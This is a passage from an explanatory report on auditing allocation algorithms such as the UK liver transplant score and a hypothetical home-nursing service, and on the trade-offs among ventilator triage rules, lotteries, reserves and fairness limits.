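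### 6. Check whether the score predicts something it should not

A score meant to measure one thing may be better at predicting another. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a statistical test for this. A score has discriminant validity if it predicts the outcomes it is meant to predict better than it predicts an impermissible one, such as race. The auditor chooses both kinds of outcome, all of them yes-or-no, and then follows four steps:

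1. Use a separate set of records to convert the score into a probability for each outcome.
2. For each person and outcome, calculate the loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and 0.5 gives 0.69.
3. For each person, rank the outcomes from the lowest loss to the highest.
4. Average the impermissible outcome's rank over everyone, and compare it with the averages that result from shuffling the losses at random.

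With three permissible outcomes and one impermissible outcome, the ranks run from 1 to 4, so the impermissible outcome's rank would average 2.5 by chance. The score passes if the actual average is clearly higher. If there is only one permissible outcome, the auditor compares the two losses directly.

Coston first tried the test on a law school admissions model that predicted first-year grades from test scores and earlier grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes (the three permissible ones plus gender) for 45.7 per cent of people. It failed for race, which was the best predicted for 91 per cent. A second model, which Coston trained to conceal race, seemed acceptable on simple correlations (0.10 with race and 0.16 with first-year grades) but also failed the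 test.

The second trial used COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome. COMPAS did not pass for age under 25 or for race, though it came very close for race. Coston treats such results as inconclusive, because a sound score can fail when there is too little data.

A score can also fail because a group is very large or very small. About 93 per cent of the people in the law school data were white. A useless model that gave everyone a 93 per cent chance of being white would have an average loss of about 0.25, while a similar model that gave everyone a 50 per cent chance of an outcome that half of people achieve would have a loss of 0.69. Converting the scores to probabilities does not remove this advantage. Both law school models passed the race test when Coston skipped the conversion. She takes this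 as a sign that the conversion recovers hidden information about race, but the group's size could also explain the result.

Another measure supports the finding that the first model fails. The model scored a randomly chosen white person higher than a randomly chosen non-white person 89 per cent of the time. It scored a randomly chosen person with above-median first-year grades higher than one with below-median grades only 63 per cent of the time. These figures do not depend on group size, so the first model probably tracks race. The second model's failure is less certain.

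In the nursing example, only 2 per cent of patients are marked as disabled, so almost any score would fail for disability. A fairer test is how much the score reduces each loss relative to a prediction based only on how common the outcome is.

| Outcome | Loss from frequency alone | Loss using the score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admission (30% of patients) | 0.611 | 0.550 | 10% |
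| Marked as disabled (2%) | 0.098 | 0.097 | 1% |
| Lives within ten miles of the hospital (50%) | 0.693 | 0.603 | 13% |

The score contains little information about disability, but it is better at predicting where patients live than at predicting emergency admissions. People who live near the hospital use it more, so they appear to have more hospital days that could be avoided. An auditor who tested only legally protected groups would have missed this.

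For the liver score, an auditor could have compared how well it predicted death without a transplant with how well it predicted survival after one. Because the score mostly measures need, it would probably have predicted death much better, which would be a warning sign in a score meant to measure benefit.

### 7. Check calibration and estimate the weights

Checking calibration by group requires real outcomes, and the records usually lack half of them. The nursing service can see how patients fare on the programme, but not how the same patients would have fared without it. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy figures based only on people the system selected can be misleading.

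Suppose 10 of the 50 disabled patients on the programme had an emergency admission. If all 200 disabled patients had been on it, anywhere from 10 to 160 of them could have had one, or 5 to 80 per cent. To narrow that range, the auditor has to make an assumption or run an experiment. The auditor could assume that patients with similar records would have similar outcomes, whether or not they got a place. Allocating some places near the cutoff by lottery is more reliable.

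Liu and colleagues show that even when some outcomes are missing, an auditor can sometimes construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever those outcomes were. This could help in American employment cases, where an employer may have to adopt a less discriminatory alternative if one exists. Their October 2026 draft does not yet apply the method to real data.

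In the example, several years of lotteries show that disabled patients avoid 15 hospital days when the software predicts 12. A disabled patient who needs 30 nursing hours must have a predicted gain of 24 days to get a place, which corresponds to a true gain of 30 days. A nondisabled patient who needs 20 hours, and whose prediction is accurate, must gain 16 days. The implied weight is 16 ÷ 30, or about 0.53. The cost term alone would make it 0.67, and the prediction error lowers it to 0.53.

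Checking calibration only against the system's own target is a common mistake. If every five-year prediction in the liver score had been perfect, the score would have passed this check and still disadvantaged younger patients. The check would have been more useful for the cancer error, which was a fault in the predictions themselves.

### 8. Publish the weights and set a date to repeat

The service should publish the weights in sentences that patients can understand, such as "a hospital day avoided counts half as much if you need two nurses" and "people in care homes cannot get a place". The people listed in the second step can then judge whether the reasons are good enough. They might accept the cost term because it lets the programme treat more people, but still object to the care-home rule.

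The service must decide how much power to give the people it consults. Consultation achieves little if nobody has to respond to it, as when a patient representative criticized the liver score's five-year limit three years before launch. It can also be slow. Narayanan and colleagues describe a public process for redesigning American kidney allocation that uncovered flaws the developers had not anticipated. The process took a decade, and a far worse system stayed in use during that time.

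NHS Blood and Transplant should repeat at least the reach and paired-case tests after every software change, as well as auditing on a fixed date. In September 2019, an update to Britain's kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally changed which patients appeared in the liver ranking. The change lasted eight days, and the service calls it "unexpected and untested". In May 2023 the service also set one of the score's factors, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero.

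### What an auditor can do with limited access

An auditor with only **query access** can submit cases and see the results, which is enough to run the reach and paired-case tests, much as Sarah Meredith did with the liver score's web calculator. But the auditor's cases may not resemble the real population, and *P2NIA* (2025) shows that this can bias the result. It proposes that the system's operator release an artificial dataset that imitates the system's behaviour without exposing anyone's records. The auditor would then have to trust the operator to imitate that behaviour accurately.

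**Decision logs** show who was actually served, and auditors can compare them with later outcomes to check calibration. According to BBC figures reported by Social Care Today, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days for a liver before the new score, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. The gap later grew to 156 days. These figures justify an investigation, but they cannot show whether the five-year limit caused the change.

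**With access to the full model**, including its code and training data, an auditor can verify the equation and retrain the model on other targets. For language models, the auditor can also run a different kind of paired-case test. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes changing a model's internal representation of a concept such as gender, instead of changing words in the prompt, and compares this with query-only testing in court, credit, admissions and medical tasks. The method might reveal a reliance on gender that swapping names and pronouns would miss.

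### Do real audits examine the target?

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) describes the purpose of the 2025 review of the liver scheme as making sure "that no patients are disadvantaged", and the review committee's draft recommended replacing benefit with need. But the review came seven years after the scheme began.

Such audits are probably unusual, though it is unclear how common they are. Public scrutiny tends to focus on inputs, and Coston points out that standard evaluations often test a model against the same proxy it learned from, so they can't reveal that the proxy is wrong.

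Official rules do little to correct this. The American rule on decision support tools directs hospitals to examine the inputs, and Ceccon and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act does not define how to check for bias. A developer could therefore check the inputs carefully without questioning the target.

### Passing an audit without serving anyone new

Critics can object that an organization may pass every audit test and still serve the same people. The nursing service, for example, could raise the software's maximum prediction from 30 days to 33. A patient who needs two nurses could then score up to 0.825, above the cutoff, and the system would pass a yes-or-no reach test. But if none of the 50 real patients has a predicted gain above 28 days, they would all still miss out.

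A developer can also keep retraining a model until one version passes. If each of 20 bad versions has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. Coston's procedure makes the test stricter as the number of versions grows, but this works only if the developer declares them all. If the model keeps failing, she recommends reconsidering what it should predict rather than adjusting it until it passes.

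The objection is a good reason to report numbers of people alongside test results. The nursing service could be required to publish how many patients in each group receive a place before and after the audit: the 50 who need two nurses, the 200 marked as disabled and the 400 in care homes. It could also commit in advance to changing the objective if a group has no realistic chance of a place. An audit that leaves the list of patients unchanged has not always failed, since the people affected might examine the weights and decide to keep them. But the service would have to defend that result openly, including to the patients who still had no nurse.

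## What could replace a biased objective, and who loses under each choice?

The home-nursing service could help patients who need two nurses by dropping the cost term from its score. It would still have only 3,000 places, so some patients who now have a nurse would lose theirs. When there is not enough for everyone, any replacement for a biased objective moves the shortage to other people. The replacement may still be fairer, but the service should find out who would lose care before it switches.

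In the earlier case of two ventilators and three patients, who goes without depends on the objective. Patient A has the most years ahead, B has a muscle disease, and C is 70 and would gain the most in short-term survival. In the table, A and B are assumed to be younger than C.

| Rule | Who gets a ventilator | Expected lives saved | Expected life-years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most QALYs | A and C | 1.2 | 33.4 |
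| Most QALYs, with one place reserved for disabled patients | A and B | 1.1 | 37.0 |
| Best short-term survival | C and B | 1.3 | 20.4 |
| Youngest first | A and B | 1.1 | 37.0 |
| Equal lottery | Each has a two-in-three chance | 1.2 | 30.3 |
| Best short-term survival, with a limit on unequal chances | C, plus A or B by coin toss | 1.25 | 26.9 |

A lottery also implies weights. It gives A and C the same chance of a ventilator, although A's survival gain is 0.5 and C's is 0.7. This amounts to counting each unit of A's gain 1.4 times as much as each unit of C's in the welfare sum.

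### Counting only short-term survival

The American disability settlements left in place something close to ranking patients by their chance of leaving hospital alive. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) assess eight simple rules and write that saving the most lives seems to need no special justification, because each life is valuable. The rule also avoids comparing one life with another.

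A rule that counts only short-term survival disadvantages patients who have more years left to live. Persad and colleagues ask whether a hospital should save one 20-year-old who might live another 60 years, or three 70-year-olds who could live only 10 more each. The short-term rule would save the three, for a total of 30 years of life instead of 60. Persad and colleagues don't say which choice is right, but they conclude that counting lives is not enough.

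The usual reply to the Arizona complainants, who opposed counting later years, is that a hospital that ignores life expectancy wastes years of life.

*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) estimated such losses from the records of 3,707 ventilator admissions in a hospital system in Rochester, New York. The study simulated a shortage with one ventilator for every two patients. The simulation paired patients at random, gave the ventilator to whichever patient the rule ranked higher, and assumed that the other died. The table shows how much each rule saved compared with a lottery.

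| Rule | Extra lives per 1,000 patients | Extra life-years per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year age bands, youngest first | 29.1 | 3,419 |
| Colorado (SOFA, other illnesses and age) | 26.3 | 2,681 |
| SOFA score alone | 16.6 | 842 |
| New York (three SOFA bands) | 13.1 | 409 |
| Maryland (SOFA bands and a penalty for severe illness) | 8.5 | 423 |

New York's rule is based only on short-term survival. Maryland's also penalizes patients who are likely to die within a year, yet it saved fewer lives than New York's and almost the same number of life-years. The penalty may not explain the whole difference, because the two rules use different SOFA bands and the researchers had to estimate one-year survival from diagnosis codes. Still, the result suggests that penalizing severe illness does not necessarily save many years of life.

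Age made a much larger difference. About 90 per cent of patients aged 25 to 34 survived, compared with 50 per cent of those over 85, so favouring the young saved more lives as well as more years. Herington and colleagues found no overall conflict between saving lives and saving years. The conflict in the three-patient example arises because C is the oldest and has the most to gain. Such patients are probably less common in real hospitals, but an age rule would turn them away despite their good chances.

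The Rochester simulation omits an important feature of many protocols, which let hospitals take a ventilator from a patient who is not improving. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, describe a model that reassesses patients every day. They used it to test eight triage rules, including a lottery, on records of 2,365 patients from New York City's first Covid-19 wave, and plan to publish the results separately.

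### An equal lottery

Supporters of a lottery argue that everyone's wish to stay alive deserves the same respect. The philosopher John Taurek went further in 1977 and denied that saving five people is always better than saving one, because no single person suffers all five losses. Persad and colleagues point out that lotteries are quick, require little information about patients and resist corruption. Lotteries also don't use predictions of survival, so errors in those predictions for a particular group cannot affect the result.

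More people die under a lottery. In the three-patient example, the lottery saves 1.2 expected lives instead of a possible 1.3. In the Rochester data, it saved 13 fewer people per thousand than New York's rule and 29 fewer than the age bands. The difference depends on the size of the shortage. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, the age bands saved only about 5 more people per thousand than the lottery. In the Boston data, Riviello and colleagues found that the priority score led to significantly fewer modelled deaths than a lottery at every cutoff except the strictest.

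Persad and colleagues object to choosing at random when one patient could gain 40 years and another only 4 months. They would keep lotteries for patients who are roughly equal. *Lottery or Triage* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025) recounts similar advice from Emanuel and colleagues, who wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2020 that hospitals should maximize benefits but choose at random among patients with similar prospects. New York's 2015 guidelines also allow a lottery when clinical evidence cannot separate adult patients. According to Han and Koch, the state rejected first-come, first-served as a tiebreaker because it penalizes disadvantaged people.

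A tiebreaker can determine most of the outcomes. About 86 per cent of the Rochester admissions had SOFA scores from 1 to 7, which put them in New York's top band. Whenever two of these patients competed for a ventilator, the lottery decided who got it. This helps explain why New York's rule saved fewer people than ranking patients by the same score without bands.

### Priority to the worst off

A hospital could instead start with whoever is worst off, but it would have to say in what respect. If none of the three patients could survive without a ventilator, they are equally badly off now. B is worst off by quality score, and the youngest patient is worst off by years lived so far.

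Ranking patients by current sickness fits the common feeling that doctors should rescue whoever is closest to death. It makes most sense in a temporary shortage, when healthier patients can wait and be saved later. Persad and colleagues reject it for organs, where the shortage is permanent. A patient whose liver disease is slowly worsening may eventually be worse off than someone who is sicker today, and saving that patient later means refusing someone else. They also report that some transplant centres misrepresented patients' health to get organs sooner. These objections matter for the British liver service, whose draft review recommended a score based on need.

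Persad and colleagues prefer to define the worst off as people who would die having lived the fewest years. Strictly applied, this definition would put a two-month-old baby ahead of a 20-year-old, which they think is wrong because the older person has plans and relationships that need a full life to complete. Their "complete lives system" therefore gives the highest priority to people aged roughly 15 to 40. It also considers prognosis and the number of lives saved, uses lotteries when people have similar claims and, in public health emergencies, favours people who are needed to save others.

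Older patients like C lose under this system. Persad and colleagues deny that this is unfair discrimination, because everyone who is 65 now was once 25 and would have had priority then. That reply is less convincing for B, because the system also gives lower priority to young people who are unlikely to live a complete life. Someone with a muscle disease could rank below healthier people of the same age at every stage of life. Persad and colleagues criticize QALYs partly because the quality scores disadvantage disabled people, but their own use of prognosis would still disadvantage those who are likely to die young.

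*Standing By Our Principles* (2010) responds to two critics, Kerstein and Bognar, who favour putting the sickest first and taking quality of life into account. Taking quality of life into account would bring back the discount on B's years that disability groups oppose.

### Reserving places for a group

Most triage protocols combine everything they consider into one score. Task forces in New York and Minnesota wanted to favour health workers and other essential staff, who might go on to save more lives. They considered giving these workers extra points in such a score, but realized that in a severe shortage the workers could receive every ventilator. New York's group found it unacceptable that none might be left for other people, including children. Both states dropped the priority, as the economist Sönmez (2024) recounts in *Minimalist Market Design*.

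In *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (2020), Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues proposed a reserve system instead. A hospital divides its supply into categories and ranks patients separately for each one. With ten ventilators, it could allocate eight by SOFA score and give essential workers first claim on the other two. This avoids having to decide how many SOFA points a nurse's job is worth, but someone still has to choose how many ventilators to reserve.

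Sönmez reports that the economists spoke to dozens of health officials over the following year, and that many officials and ethicists came to support or adopt reserves for vaccines and treatments. *Do Black and Indigenous Communities Receive their Fair Share of Vaccines* (2020) finds that under federal guidelines from 2018, these communities would have received a much smaller share of vaccines than their share of Covid-19 deaths. It proposes a reserve that gives people from deprived neighbourhoods preference for part of the supply.

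In the three-patient example, a hospital that maximizes QALYs could reserve one ventilator for disabled patients. B would then get a ventilator instead of C. This would reduce QALYs by 0.72 and expected lives saved by 0.1, but add 3.6 life-years because B has more years ahead than C. Only C would lose out, despite having done nothing to cause the bias against B. In general, a reserve takes places from the people who would only just have qualified without it, and they may be disadvantaged in other ways.

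The order in which a hospital fills the categories also affects who gets a place. Suppose it ranks patients by short-term survival and reserves one ventilator for people from a deprived neighbourhood, home to C and a fourth patient, D, whose survival gain is 0.4. If the hospital fills the reserved place first, C takes it and B takes the other, as if there were no reserve. If it fills the open place first, C takes that one, D gets the reserved ventilator instead of B, and expected lives saved fall from 1.3 to 1.1. Sönmez describes a similar problem in Boston, where the way the school system handled priorities for pupils living within walking distance had unintended results from 2005 to 2013.

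### Limiting how far groups may differ

A designer can also keep the original objective but limit how unequal the results may be. As one remedy for the British liver score, Narayanan and colleagues suggest maximizing benefit while keeping the ages of recipients roughly in line with what society considers fair.

Suppose a hospital has two ventilators for three patients, A, B and C. It wants to save the most lives, but no patient's chance of a ventilator may be more than 50 percentage points above another's. It could give one ventilator to C and toss a coin between A and B for the other. Or it could give B and C each an 83 per cent chance and A a 33 per cent chance. Both plans meet the limit and save 1.25 expected lives, but B's chance is much better under the second, so the limit alone does not determine who loses because of it.

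Limits can also do harm when groups have different needs. Liang and Lu (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* that common limits of this kind conflict with maximizing welfare in at least some populations. In a version of their example, 80 per cent of group one need a treatment, 80 per cent of group two do not, and doctors know only each patient's group. Treating everyone in group one and nobody in group two is the right decision for 80 per cent of each group.

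Equalized odds, a widely used limit, requires that people who need the treatment have the same chance of getting it in both groups, and likewise for people who don't need it. Here, doctors can meet it only by treating the same share of each group, which gives the right decision for just 50 per cent of patients overall. Neither group does better on average, and at least one does worse. But the limit can help people in group two who need treatment and would otherwise have no chance of getting it. Real doctors usually know more about their patients, so the conflict is often milder.

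Herington and colleagues found a trade-off between equality and survival. Compared with a lottery, New York's rule saved a similar number of extra lives in each group, with 16 per thousand Black patients, 11 per thousand Hispanic patients and 14 per thousand white patients. The age bands saved an extra 102, 144 and 4 per thousand, respectively. The Black and Hispanic patients were younger on average, which probably explains much of the difference.

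They describe choosing New York's rule for the sake of equality as "levelling down", which means holding some groups back with little benefit to anyone else. That description understates what white patients would lose under the age bands. White patients made up about three-quarters of admissions, so a difference of 9 lives per thousand comes to about 25 more deaths among them across the whole dataset. About 70 more Black and Hispanic patients would survive, so the age bands clearly save more people, but the loss to older white patients is substantial.

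In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues suggest setting a minimum level of welfare instead of a maximum level of inequality. In their example, one system gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Someone who cared only about equality would choose the first, although four of the five people would be better off under the second.

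One method trains a model to be as accurate as possible while keeping average welfare above a floor, with extra benefit counting for more when it goes to people who have less. In tests, raising the floor made the models less accurate but consistently narrowed differences in error rates between groups. Because the floor applies to the average, it does not guarantee any particular group a minimum.

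### Who should choose?

Medical experts can estimate how many people each rule would save, but they can't determine from those estimates whether giving B a place justifies taking it from C. Persad and colleagues write that there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation. Narayanan and colleagues add that automation has favoured utilitarian objectives because they are easier to calculate. They don't oppose such objectives, but think a society should adopt them through a democratic process, not because they are convenient.

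The public may prefer to leave the decision to experts. Thomas and colleagues surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 500 Covid-19 vaccines for 1,000 nurses. Half rated a lottery, and half rated an independent committee of doctors who would choose the nurses with the most to gain. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the committee, and the committee was more popular in every country.

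This is strong evidence that lotteries are unpopular, but weaker evidence that people trust experts to choose the objective. The committee's objective was already fixed, so respondents may have favored the committee more for its goal of greatest benefit than for its doctors. Majority support also gives small groups only limited protection, especially if most people misjudge what life with a disability is like.

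The people affected often notice problems that others miss, as with the liver score's five-year limit, but their interests conflict. If A, B and C voted between any two rules that each leave out a different patient, the two who could be left out would vote for opposite rules, and the third would have no stake in the result. Patients and the public could agree more easily before anyone knows who will need the ventilator. Persad and colleagues argue that an allocation system must be understandable and open to public discussion and revision, though they warn that a fair procedure cannot guarantee a just result.

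The redesign of American kidney allocation shows a benefit and a drawback of public participation. Participation can uncover flaws and make the final system more legitimate, according to Narayanan and colleagues, but patients had to wait a decade for the new rules. In 2009, Persad and colleagues wrote that kidneys were allocated mainly by waiting time. They criticized such queues for favouring well-off patients, who could join several lists at once. Patients who could not join several lists had the most to lose from the delay.

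Massachusetts moved much faster. On 7 April 2020, it published triage guidelines that lowered the priority of patients with long-term illnesses. Advocates objected that this would disadvantage disabled people and minority groups, and on 20 April the state replaced the illness score with doctors' estimates of life expectancy. Riviello and colleagues later found no significant racial gap in either measure alone, but found one in the total score, which also included SOFA. Their small sample could have hidden a gap in one of the parts. Still, the state had changed the criticized part of the formula before anyone could check whether it was the cause of the gap.
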